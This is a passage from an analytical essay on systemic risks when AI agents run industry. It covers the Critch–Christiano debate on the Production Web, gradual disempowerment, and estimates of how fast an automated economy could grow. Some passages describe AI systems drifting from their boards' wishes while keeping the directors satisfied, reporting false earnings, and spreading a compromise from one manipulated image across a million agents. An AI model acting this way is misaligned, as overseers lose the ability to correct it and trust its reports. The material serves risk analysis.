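Copies can also react to the same event at the same moment. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes this herding in a thought experiment about an electricity grid run by AI agents. In mining, for example, if 400 electric haul trucks each charge at one megawatt and their agents all wait for the same drop in the electricity price, demand can rise by 400 megawatts at once, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. If the price then jumps, the trucks may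 all stop charging together. Each truck's agent would save money by waiting if the others didn't do the same.

Uniformity also helps attackers. In simulations by Gu's group, one manipulated image could compromise a network of up to a million agents through their ordinary exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, for example, reaching a million takes about 20 steps.

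Similar models sometimes work together better than varied ones, so variety is not always safer. In the emergency-vehicle experiment, two models with the same background coordinated far better than two with different training, and the cheapest supply chain in the Beer Game ran on four copies of one model. Companies that want smooth cooperation therefore have a reason to choose the model their suppliers use. In inspection and emergency control, however, a second system is useful mainly when it detects what the first one missed.

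### What carries over to mines and factories

Physical industry is slower than a stock exchange. A shipload of ore takes days or weeks to arrive, and no mine can increase its output by 27 percent overnight. If every stage in the truck example checked its orders once a week, the refinery's jump would come weeks after the extra truck sale, and a manager would have time to ask the customer what was going on.

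Real industries may also be steadier than the Beer Game. In American industry data, Cachon, Randall and Schmidt's *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (2007) found the effect among wholesalers but not in most manufacturing industries or in retail generally. Manufacturers have a reason to smooth out changes, since hiring, overtime and idle machines are expensive. Software designed to account for these costs could do the same, but software designed only to avoid running out of parts might not.

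However, stocks and delays can also cause problems. A warehouse can absorb a small surge, but refilling it adds to the next order, which is how the 1 percent rise became 27 percent. Long delivery times hide mistakes, because an agent that has already ordered enough may see empty shelves for another two weeks and order again.

Some parts of a production network move much faster than shipping. Agents can sign contracts in seconds, and electricity supply has to match demand all the time. Metals markets are also fast, and the CFTC (2019) reported that the automated share of trading in metals futures, including gold, silver and copper, had risen from 54.1 to 67.6 percent. If a mine's planning software followed these prices closely, a brief crash could change which rock the mine blasted that afternoon.

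Physical damage is harder to undo than a market crash, where prices might recover within the hour. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled many of the trades made at the most extreme prices, but a mine can't reverse an explosion or restore a drained aquifer. Stopping a physical process can also do damage. A futures exchange can pause for five seconds at almost no cost, but if an aluminium smelter loses power for more than a few hours, the metal can solidify in its cells, and the restart may take months.

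The most expensive physical mistakes may be investments. If the refinery takes the jump to 127 as lasting growth and expands to handle it, but demand then settles at 101, about a fifth of its capacity will stand idle. The company will still have to repay the loan for the expansion, so its software may look for more buyers, perhaps at prices so low that other refineries close. Correcting the mistake by then will mean closing a plant, even though the original error will be easy to find in the order records.

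## Would it be enough for every system to do what its owner wants?

If every AI system did what its owner wanted, many failures would disappear. For example, no factory's software would report false earnings to the factory's owners. Owners could still harm one another and the people around them, as the four companies in the battery queue did. It is harder to say whether people could lose control of industry altogether while every system obeyed its owner. Andrew Critch thinks they could, but Paul Christiano thinks a disaster that large would need systems that don't obey. They argued about this in 2021 in the comments on Critch's essay about the Production Web, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

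### Who gets the output?

Christiano accepted that competition would push companies to automate, trade quickly and reinvest most of what they earn. But a company whose software served its shareholders well would do all of this too. It would be as efficient as its rivals and could still use its resources as its shareholders wished. If the shareholders ran short of food or clean water, it would work as hard to supply them as it had to build factories. A story in which the shareholders die while their companies flourish must therefore include a point where the companies stop serving them. Christiano asked Critch when that happens, and why.

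Critch answered by imagining a company whose chief executive is a software program. At first the program meets regularly with the board, which corrects its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the program to decide more on its own. The program warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Other companies' boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but they never manage to agree to stop.

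Christiano considered this program a central example of misalignment because it keeps the directors happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want.

The disagreement is partly about words, because Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and objects to describing nearly aligned systems as completely aligned. He pointed out that multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, whereas doing the same with 1 still gives 1. But small errors build up like this only if nobody corrects them, which is also true of the drift through layers of suppliers in Scott Alexander's ascended economy.

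Much therefore depends on how hard the corrections are, as another participant in the discussion suggested. If a small team can check the program in a couple of days, a company that skips the checks goes only slightly wrong at first, and competition is mainly to blame for what follows. If a proper check takes a large fraction of the effort of training the program, the company never had a practical way to align it, and Christiano's diagnosis fits better.

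### The cost of looking after people

Critch also needs ruthless companies to win. He argued that organisations with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to outcompete those that want something else, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano thought this advantage was tiny. Suppose that wealth grows in proportion to the share of income its owner reinvests. The average owner reinvests 99 percent, and one family reinvests 95 percent and lives on the rest. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the family's wealth has multiplied by

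10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900.

The family's share of the world's wealth has fallen by 31 percent. Christiano's rough estimate was a fall of about half, but either way the family is thousands of times richer than at the start.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he was more worried about the early years. In his example, two countries want to preserve human values, but a business culture focused only on efficiency develops in one of them, too gradually to alarm anyone. That country pulls ahead, and the other feels threatened and lets the same culture grow. The machines in this example obey the people who run these businesses, and those people don't care what happens to humanity.

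Christiano asked why such people would outcompete those who care about human welfare and also invest for the future. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence may be to copy the ruthless businesses or invest in them, and that businesses that share a simple goal may find it easier to cooperate. Christiano then asked how American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better than their governments. A company that gave its know-how to a foreign rival would lose money, and competition would put it at a disadvantage. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. But companies that serve their shareholders would make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why the ruthless ones would win.

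Even admirers of the essay question how strong the competition would be. In a later review under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, one of them objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against changes they dislike.

### What each of them conceded

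Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for the companies in his stories, though he would have said "imperfectly aligned". He said he should have made it clearer that the stories describe a failure to bargain, in which everyone takes part in a system they all think is bad. He agreed that better alignment techniques would help.

Christiano conceded that serving its owner well doesn't automatically make a system good at reaching agreements with others. He also agreed that ruthless groups would have an advantage once copying them had become the best way to gain influence, though he didn't see how they would reach that point. He supported many kinds of work on coordination and did not claim that alignment was the most important problem.

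They did not agree. Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 percent at most. Both figures are personal judgements from 2021, and he said they had fallen over the previous three years.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who sided with Christiano, found the scenarios hard to believe without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments. He argued that a few powerful states could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would tell those states' leaders that without one they would die along with everyone else. Another participant replied that leaders might trust such advisers too much, because systems that had performed well in many fields could still be poor at predicting a war.

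### Two refineries on one river

A small example can test these positions. Suppose two manganese refineries take water from the same river, and each has an agent that does exactly what its owner wants, which is to earn as much as possible. A refinery that limits its water use alone has to charge more and loses its customers to the other. If neither limits its use, the river runs low and both spend more on pumping and cleaning the water. Their yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are:

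| | B limits its water use | B takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| A limits its water use | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 0, B earns 15 |
| A takes all it can | A earns 15, B earns 0 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by taking all the water it can, and the same is true for B. Both owners end up with $7 million when they could have had $10 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents obeyed, so Critch is right that obedience doesn't guarantee a good result, even for the owners.

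A good agent would not leave it there, though. It would tell its owner that they are losing $3 million a year and propose a contract that binds both refineries to the limit. One participant asked Critch why his software executives wouldn't do exactly this. Suppose a water meter catches a cheat with probability *p*, and the contract sets a fine of *F* million dollars. Cheating then earns 15 − *pF* on average, so keeping the promise pays better if

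*F* > 5 / *p*.

If the meter detects half of all cheating, the fine has to be more than $10 million. The owners might not need fines, because fear of retaliation can keep them within the limit, just as it can keep two mines from undercutting each other. An owner who cheated would gain $5 million once and lose $3 million in every later year, which is a net loss for anyone who values a dollar next year at more than 62.5 cents today.

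With twenty refineries, an agreement would be much harder to keep. It might be unclear which refinery had cheated, retaliation would also hurt the refineries that had complied, and a new refinery could open without signing. Competition law could also hinder an agreement, as Critch noted, since rivals who agree to produce less can look like a cartel.

The table doesn't include the town downstream. The owners would choose the limit that earned them the most, and that might still leave the town's wells dry, even though the owners' agents had obeyed them and bargained successfully.

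The river example doesn't support Critch's larger claim that competition could push people out altogether. Even in the worst case, two human owners each receive $7 million a year and can spend it however they like. They would lose that income only if their agents stopped paying them or somebody took it by force.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI doesn't have to consist of general agents. It could instead take the form of many services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a battery, another might check the design for fire risks, and a third might compare suppliers. Developing new services would itself be a service. Drexler argued that such a collection could do everything people want from a general agent without any system having long-term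 goals of its own, so the service that designs the battery, for example, would have no reason to acquire a mine.

However, services joined together may behave like one agent. Suppose a refinery's planning service sends its schedule to a service that runs the pumps, then receives the profit figures and adjusts the schedule to raise them. Together, the services pursue profit over many steps, even if each does only a small task. Managers also have a reason to remove the people who pass work between the services, because people are slow. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen made the related argument that systems able to choose their own actions would learn better and be more useful, so the market would favour them.

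Drexler denied that a system of services amounts to a single agent with a single goal. The parts can have different developers and different tasks, and people can use some of them to check others. This is an advantage, but it depends on people keeping the services separate. If every service runs on the same model, the checks are much weaker, because copies tend to miss the same things.

In the river example, bounded services would prevent a refinery's software from developing plans of its own. They would not change the profits in the table, so managers who base their decisions on those profits would still set the pumps to take as much water as they can. A separate service that measured the river for both companies could make an agreement easier to enforce.

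### When companies no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers, who can strike, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do this work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to look after people. The effects can reinforce one another, since companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence governments that no longer depend on taxpayers.

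For example, suppose each of the two refineries employs people from the town, who strike whenever their refinery takes too much water, and the strikes cost it $8 million a year. A refinery that takes all it can now earns $7 million if the other limits its use, and loses $1 million if the other doesn't. If it limits its own use, it earns $10 million or nothing in those same cases, so limiting is the better choice either way. If robots then replace the workers, whose willingness to strike had kept the river full, the original table applies again. Both refineries go back to draining the river, although their owners and agents want the same thing as before.

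Real workers may be less helpful, because people whose jobs depend on a refinery often defend it against complaints about pollution. Labour is also only one source of power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in democracies they vote in large numbers and governments try hard to please them. Norway has remained democratic while earning a lot from oil, which takes few workers to produce, though it had strong institutions before it found oil.

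Critics also say that Kulveit and colleagues put too much weight on economic effects that are weak and slow. They think that if people lose control to AI systems that obey their owners, the more likely cause is an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying, and that preventing those may take quite different policies. They seem right about speed, since a coup can succeed in a day. But the two dangers are connected, because a ruler who doesn't need people to work or fight for him has less to fear from them after seizing power.

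Critics also expect aligned AI systems to warn people early and help them respond. A supporter of Kulveit's view imagined how this might fail. A citizen asks an AI system whether people are losing their influence, and it answers that they are and that the government needs drastic reform. But its overseers work with that government, and the system won't help with anything that might destabilise it.

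### What each view would change

| View | Remedy | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Make it cheap for companies to use software that serves its owners and tells them the truth | The agents explain the losses to their owners and draft a contract |
| Critch | Reduce competitive pressure and help companies make promises that others can check | Both refineries accept the same limit at the same time |
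| Drexler | Give software bounded tasks and use separate services to check the results | People set the limit, and an independent service measures the water |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Protect human influence that doesn't depend on people's work | The town has a say over the river even if nobody there works at a refinery |

These remedies are compatible, and Critch and Christiano disagreed mainly about which one most needs more researchers. Critch thought companies would work hard on alignment anyway because they want products that do what they ask, so he wanted new researchers to study how AI-run companies could bargain and govern themselves jointly. Christiano replied that companies could try hard and still fail. He also doubted the value of some of Critch's technical proposals, such as research on training many agents together, and preferred to help existing people and institutions coordinate.

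Critch also recommends learning from what sociologists call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents. Their procedures work no matter who is on duty, just as the harmful processes in his stories continue when the participants change.

### How 272 experts rated the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

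One of the 24 categories was multi-agent risks, which covered conflict and collusion between agents, cascading failures, security weaknesses and a lack of trust. The experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, which for 109 of them included this one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once assuming no additional precautions and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

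The experts did not rate multi-agent risks among the five most severe, which averaged 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5 without extra precautions. With precautions, they put the chance of a multi-agent catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent.

Two other categories are more relevant to the argument between Critch and Christiano. Without extra precautions, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) and misaligned AI about 17 percent. With precautions, the estimates fell to 7 and 9 percent. The panel thus rated the two dangers about equally, although different groups of experts rated each one. Also, "competitive dynamics" referred to a race between AI developers or states, which is narrower than the pressure on ordinary companies in the Production Web.

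The categories also overlap. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate danger. An expert might, for example, count a cyberattack by agents working together only under cyberattacks, so the multi-agent rating may be too low. Another expert feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they couldn't switch them off to find out what was wrong.

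Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The $100 billion threshold is low compared with the harm in any of Critch's stories. A wave of bankruptcies among automated companies could cause losses above it without killing anyone or reducing people's control over the surviving companies.

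## How fast could an automated industry copy itself with today's methods?

If machines did all the work and production otherwise stayed as it is, industry could probably double its output in one to three years. The doubling time depends mainly on how people power the industry and how much of its output they consume. By comparison, a national economy growing at 3 percent a year takes 23 years to double.

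The most detailed estimate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. He took official statistics on what American industries use and produce, assumed that robots and computers replaced the workers, and calculated how fast the whole economy could then reproduce itself. His calculation copies every industry at once, including those that make chips and bearings, so it avoids the problem that the lunar factory's designers had with parts that a small factory couldn't make.

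### What industries buy from one another

An input-output table has a row and a column for every industry, and each entry shows how much of one industry's product another industry uses. The entry for aluminium in aircraft manufacturing, for example, shows the value of the aluminium that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder says he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The US government now surveys businesses every five years and takes years to compile the answers, so the latest full tables describe 2017.

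These tables cover only what industries use up. A steel mill also needs furnaces and buildings, which last for years but gradually wear out, and other official statistics record how much of this capital each industry holds. Together, the two sets of data give a balance for the whole economy:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output. *A* is the amount of each product that a dollar of output uses up, and *D* is the amount needed each year to replace worn-out capital. *B* is the stock of equipment and buildings that an industry needs for each dollar of yearly output, and *g* is the growth rate. The right side is everything the economy does with the output on the left.

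This equation assumes that households consume nothing and that all output left after production and repairs goes into more capacity. *g* is therefore the fastest steady rate at which the economy can grow. Economists call it the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who also studied self-reproducing machines.

### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel, and machines are its only form of capital. A dollar's worth of machines contains 40 cents' worth of steel. To make a dollar's worth of machines per year, a factory needs 75 cents' worth of machines, and to make a dollar's worth of steel per year, a mill needs $1.25 worth. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. If *m* is the yearly output of machines and *s* the yearly output of steel, then

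*s* = 0.4*m*

*m* = (0.1 + *g*) × (0.75*m* + 1.25*s*).

The first line means that all the steel goes into machines. The second means that the new machines have to replace a tenth of the existing stock and also expand the stock at rate *g*. Putting the first line into the second turns the last bracket into 1.25*m*, so

*g* = 1/1.25 − 0.1 = 0.7.

With $125 million worth of machines, this economy would use $75 million worth to make machines and $50 million worth to make steel. Each year, the mill would produce $40 million of steel, which is what the factory needs to build $100 million of new machines. $12.5 million of the new machines would replace worn-out ones, and the other $87.5 million would expand the original stock by 70 percent. At that rate, the economy would double in about a year.

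It reaches this rate only with the right mix of industries. If the mill had only $40 million of machines, it would make $32 million of steel, enough for $80 million of new machines. Growth would drop to 0.54, and part of the machine factory would stand idle.

### From two industries to 398

Binder solved the same problem for 398 American industries. He used statistics on about 60 types of equipment and building to work out what each industry's capital consists of, and added about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities that the figures for private companies leave out. He then computed the one rate at which all the industries could grow while still supplying each other.

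If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, industry would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year. But many factories stand idle at night and at weekends. If they had staff round the clock and stopped only for things like maintenance and tool changes, the rate would be 0.85. If no machine ever stopped, it would be 1.38, which means doubling every six months. Binder expects the rate for a fully automated economy to fall between 0.85 and 1.38.

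Ordinary economic growth is much slower than these rates, partly because today's economy puts little of its output into expansion. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them.

The fastest-growing economy would also produce a very different mix of things. Construction's share of output would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, and machinery's from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. Robots would account for 1.4 percent and data centres for 0.5 percent. The United States would need several years to change over to this mix.

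Binder then adds more realistic assumptions one at a time. Each row of the table includes the assumptions in the rows above it, and the doubling times are for plants staffed round the clock.

| Assumption | Plants run as now | Staffed round the clock | Never stopping | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
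| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| New capital takes time to start work | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| People consume much of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

The results in the first row don't depend much on features specific to the American economy. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, using less detailed data and assuming plants run as they do now. The figure was 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.68 for France. The average was 0.54, leaving out Ireland and Britain, whose data were unreliable. The US figure was also 0.54 on this coarser data, compared with 0.61 on the detailed tables, so the way statisticians group industries makes some difference. The comparison doesn't include China.

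Wear is another uncertainty. Binder assumes that a machine loses value at the same yearly rate however hard it works. If machines instead wore out in proportion to use, growth would be about 0.025 lower with round-the-clock staffing. On the other hand, official figures for wear include machines that owners scrapped for better ones, which wouldn't happen if technology stood still.

### Paying for robots and computers

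An automated economy still has to build robots to do its work. Binder assumes a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost $30,000, mainly because it contains the same sorts of parts as a car. Working nearly all the time, it could replace about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, its work would be worth about $260,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks.

Each robot also needs computing power, as does the software that replaces office workers. Binder uses a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs to conclude that one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. The server would cost $425,000, including its share of the data centre. It would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks if each worker costs $70,000 a year.

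Together these costs lower the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79, because robots and servers are a small addition to the capital that industry already needs. In the economy that makes only machines and steel, adding $5 million of robots to the $125 million of machines would cut growth from 0.70 to 0.67.

If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the growth rate would be 0.46 per year and doubling would take a year and a half. This is a fair test for robots, because it prices them at $300,000 each, roughly what custom-built humanoids cost now. It is a weaker test for computing, because the plausible range for the brain's computing power spans four orders of magnitude, and the true requirement could be a hundred times Binder's central figure. Computing gets cheaper quickly, but if the first AI systems able to run a whole factory needed that much, growth would be considerably slower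 until the cost came down.

### Ore, oil and electricity

A growing industry has to mine poorer ore, and the cost of extracting each tonne of metal rises roughly in inverse proportion to the ore's metal content. If each tonne of rock contains half as much copper, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper.

Copper is the hardest of the common metals to scale up. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes so far, nearly all of which is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates that the typical ore at the margin would then contain 0.37 percent copper, down from about 0.5 percent today, and that mining a tonne would take 1.4 times as much capital. An economy five times today's size would need twice as much capital per tonne.

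Even so, the capital needed to mine metals hardly affects growth. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. Scarcity might be a bigger problem. An economy ten times as big would need about 8 billion tonnes of copper, but Binder cites estimates of only 5 to 6 billion tonnes for all copper resources, including undiscovered ones. Manufacturers would have to use aluminium instead, which is plentiful and already carries most of the current in overhead power lines. Aluminium motors are about 30% larger for the same power, which would be acceptable in most factories.

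Oil and gas matter much more. If they needed ten times as much capital, growth would fall to 0.41. In his August essay, Binder says that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large cost increases would do little to slow growth. His calculations support this for metals but not for fuel, though the essay names oil as the one resource that would run short.

About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and reaching five times today's size would use at least 2,500 billion. An economy growing at a rate of 0.59 a year would reach five times its size in 2.7 years. Natural gas would last longer, and coal would not run out at any plausible size, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

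Binder therefore also calculates growth for an economy that has replaced fossil fuels with electricity. The figures below assume round-the-clock staffing and include the cost of robots and computing, but ignore construction delays. The solar and nuclear figures use projected costs for 2030.

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
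| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar power with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Solar panels slow growth because an economy has to build them before it gets energy from them, whereas it can dig up fuel and burn it right away. The solar figure is probably too high, since four hours of storage won't keep a factory running through the night. A real grid could combine several sources, but it would also need transmission lines and backup plants that the calculation leaves out.

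The 0.70 in Binder's summary comes from doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction need. He intends this doubling to cover poorer ore and the move away from fossil fuels, but 0.70 is much higher than his results for solar and nuclear power. His headline figure of 0.59 is therefore too optimistic for an economy that runs entirely on electricity.

### Why construction delays matter

A factory earns nothing while it is under construction. A two-year wait costs little in an economy growing at 3 percent a year, but an economy that doubles every year will be four times as large when the factory opens as it was when the factory was ordered.

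A short calculation shows the effect. Let *K* be the amount of working capital, and suppose that each dollar's worth produces *r* dollars' worth of new capital a year, which starts work after a delay of *T* years. The capital that starts work today was therefore produced by the stock of *T* years ago:

d*K*/d*t* = *r* × *K*(*t* − *T*).

If capital grows at a steady rate *g*, then the stock *T* years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−*gT*). Dividing both sides by today's stock gives

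*g* = *r* × exp(−*gT*).

The growth rate appears on both sides because waiting reduces growth more when growth is faster. To solve the equation, one can guess *g*, calculate the right side, use the result as the next guess and repeat until the number stops changing.

For *r* = 0.8 and no delay, the economy grows at a rate of 0.8 per year and doubles in 0.87 years. A half-year delay lowers the growth rate to about 0.59 and lengthens the doubling time to 1.2 years. A two-year delay lowers the growth rate to about 0.38 and lengthens the doubling time to 1.8 years. The economy grows by a factor of 2.1 during those two years, so the capital now starting work comes from a time when the economy was less than half its present size, and the growth rate is therefore less than half of 0.8.

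Long delays reduce growth less than one might expect, because an economy that grows more slowly loses less growth while it waits. With a ten-year delay, this economy would still grow at 0.16 a year and double in about 4.3 years.

Binder uses a version of this equation with separate delays for buildings and equipment, which each make up about half of the capital. A building's average delay is about half its construction time, because builders install materials throughout construction. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, while most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months, but his summary uses a more cautious average delay of six months for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction, and one month for equipment.

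These delays reduce the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59 per year. The simple formula gives the same result with an average delay of three and a half months, so it can also give a rough figure for electric power, which Binder's summary omits. Delays would reduce the growth rate from 0.45 to 0.40 for solar and from 0.50 to 0.44 for nuclear, so doubling would take 1.6 to 1.7 years. Binder said in August that electrification at today's costs would bring doubling times closer to two years than one.

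### How much would people consume?

The maximum growth rate leaves nothing for people to eat. To estimate what they might consume, Binder uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against greater consumption later. The best growth rate in that model is

(*r* − *ρ*) / *η*,

where *r* is the maximum growth rate, *ρ* measures how much less people value the future than the present, and *η* measures how quickly extra goods lose their value as people get richer. Economists' estimates of *η* mostly lie between 1 and 2. If *ρ* is close to zero, an *η* of 1 means reinvesting everything, while an *η* of 2 cuts growth from 0.59 to about 0.30. People who expected a war or another catastrophe would have a higher *ρ*, because they might not live to enjoy the results, and they would invest less.

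Binder's example gives 0.32 a year, so a little under half of the potential growth goes to consumption. The doubling time is then 26 months with round-the-clock staffing, or about 15 months if machines never stopped. His August figure of 20 months, for an economy that reinvests half its output, lies between the two.

No single planner would make this decision, though. If two countries start equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests only half its output, the other will be more than twice as big after two years. Binder expects this kind of rivalry to push countries and companies towards high investment. It could leave people with less than they would have chosen.

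Under a more cautious combination of his assumptions, the economy runs on solar or nuclear power, has the construction delays in his summary and consumes half of its potential growth. By the simple formula, it would double in about three years. During a two-year environmental review, its industry would grow to 1.6 times its original size, compared with 3.3 times at a growth rate of 0.59. Inspectors would have a much better chance of keeping up, although growth would still be faster than any large economy has sustained.

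### Two rougher estimates

In a 2025 Forethought research note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar used two simpler methods to estimate how quickly self-copying robots could double at first. Both gave a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

One method compares the value that factories add in a year with the value of their capital. The note puts American manufacturers' value added in 2022 at $2.6 billion and their physical capital at $5.4 billion, but both figures should almost certainly be in trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) gives manufacturing value added that year as $2.67 trillion. The bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) values all private equipment outside housing at $8.6 trillion in 2022, so $5.4 trillion is a reasonable order of magnitude for manufacturers' equipment and buildings. A capital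 figure of $5.4 billion would be impossible, since construction firms alone held $458 billion of fixed assets that year, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, using the bureau's data.

The slip doesn't affect the result, because the ratio is the same in billions and trillions. A table in the note also inverts the ratio, but the example in the text uses it correctly. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives 2.1 years, which Davidson and Hadshar round to two. If new factories help build more as soon as they are ready, growth compounds at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 a year, and doubling takes 1.4 years.

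They then adjust this estimate for several things the ratio doesn't include. Workers' wages are very roughly half the cost of making physical capital, and robots would still cost something, but they think running automated factories at night would more than make up for the cost of labour. They also expect highly capable AI managers to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate down to a year or less. Binder also estimates about a year, but without assuming this gain in productivity.

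The other method estimates how quickly a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months.

But a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that makes it. If owners normally spread a factory's cost over ten years, and the number of robots has to double in one, each robot has to cover ten times as much of that cost. Building factories within weeks would also be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one because AI would also replace the office workers and engineers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They trust this method less than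 the other one.

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method. Davidson and Hadshar also give different doubling times, on the order of a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years at times of high demand, though each of these industries was small compared with the economy that supplied its workers and materials. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

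### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation assumes that AI systems and robots can already do the work people do in mines, factories and power stations and on building sites. They would need to do the jobs of electricians and maintenance mechanics, but not those of doctors or babysitters. Binder argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He says they may be right, but that this is a claim about technology rather than economics.

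Binder's results can't show when rapid growth might begin, or whether it will. Grilo (2026) says in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

Binder also assumes that doubling every input doubles the output, and that companies keep using the methods of 2017. Both assumptions could make his estimate too low. Larger factories are often cheaper to run per unit of output. American companies chose their 2017 methods for factories with human workers, and robots might do better with others. Improvements in the machines themselves could raise the rate much further.

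Averaging could make the estimate too high. The tables group thousands of products into each industry and count them in dollars, so they don't show a shortage of one specialised machine if the industry as a whole has plenty of capacity. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment but notes that some specialised items take more than a year to arrive. A chip factory that lacks one of these items can't use surplus forklifts instead. Prices would also change as the economy did, and an industry that looks cheap at 2017 prices might become expensive once every other industry needed more of its product.

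Finally, in the balance equation, everything the economy doesn't use up or consume becomes new capacity. The equation doesn't account for landowners refusing to sell, officials refusing permits or boards voting against another production line.

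## How much faster could it grow if AI also improves the machines?

With known methods alone, a fully automated economy might double every four to eight months, about twice as fast as Binder's one-year baseline. If factories also improved with experience and AI invented better machines, doubling might eventually take weeks. The evidence for this faster growth is weaker, because some of the inventions exist only as calculations, while most of the known methods have worked in real factories.

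### Factories without offices

Binder's baseline copies the American factories of 2017, with robots in place of the workers. But companies designed those factories around people, who are expensive and need workspace. Later in the same series, he asks how fast the economy could grow if AI reorganised production without inventing anything.

Binder starts by removing what companies buy only because they employ people, such as office buildings, staff lunches and payroll systems. He also takes 10 percent off the cost of vehicles and industrial buildings, which would no longer need driver's cabs, toilets or car parks. These changes raise growth from about 0.68 to 0.88 a year. He trusts this step most, since a company without staff clearly doesn't need an office. He is less sure how much work would remain for lawyers, accountants and management consultants, and uses a crude guess.

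A factory overseen by people still needs workspace for them. Both growth rates also assume that permits take no time and that robot crews build as fast as anyone ever has. Growth would be slower if an owner kept inspectors on site or a government insisted on reviewing plans.

Spreading the best plants' practices adds less than the productivity gap between plants would imply. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could supply, such as good management. Part of that gain comes from using less labour, which matters less if robots have already made labour cheap.

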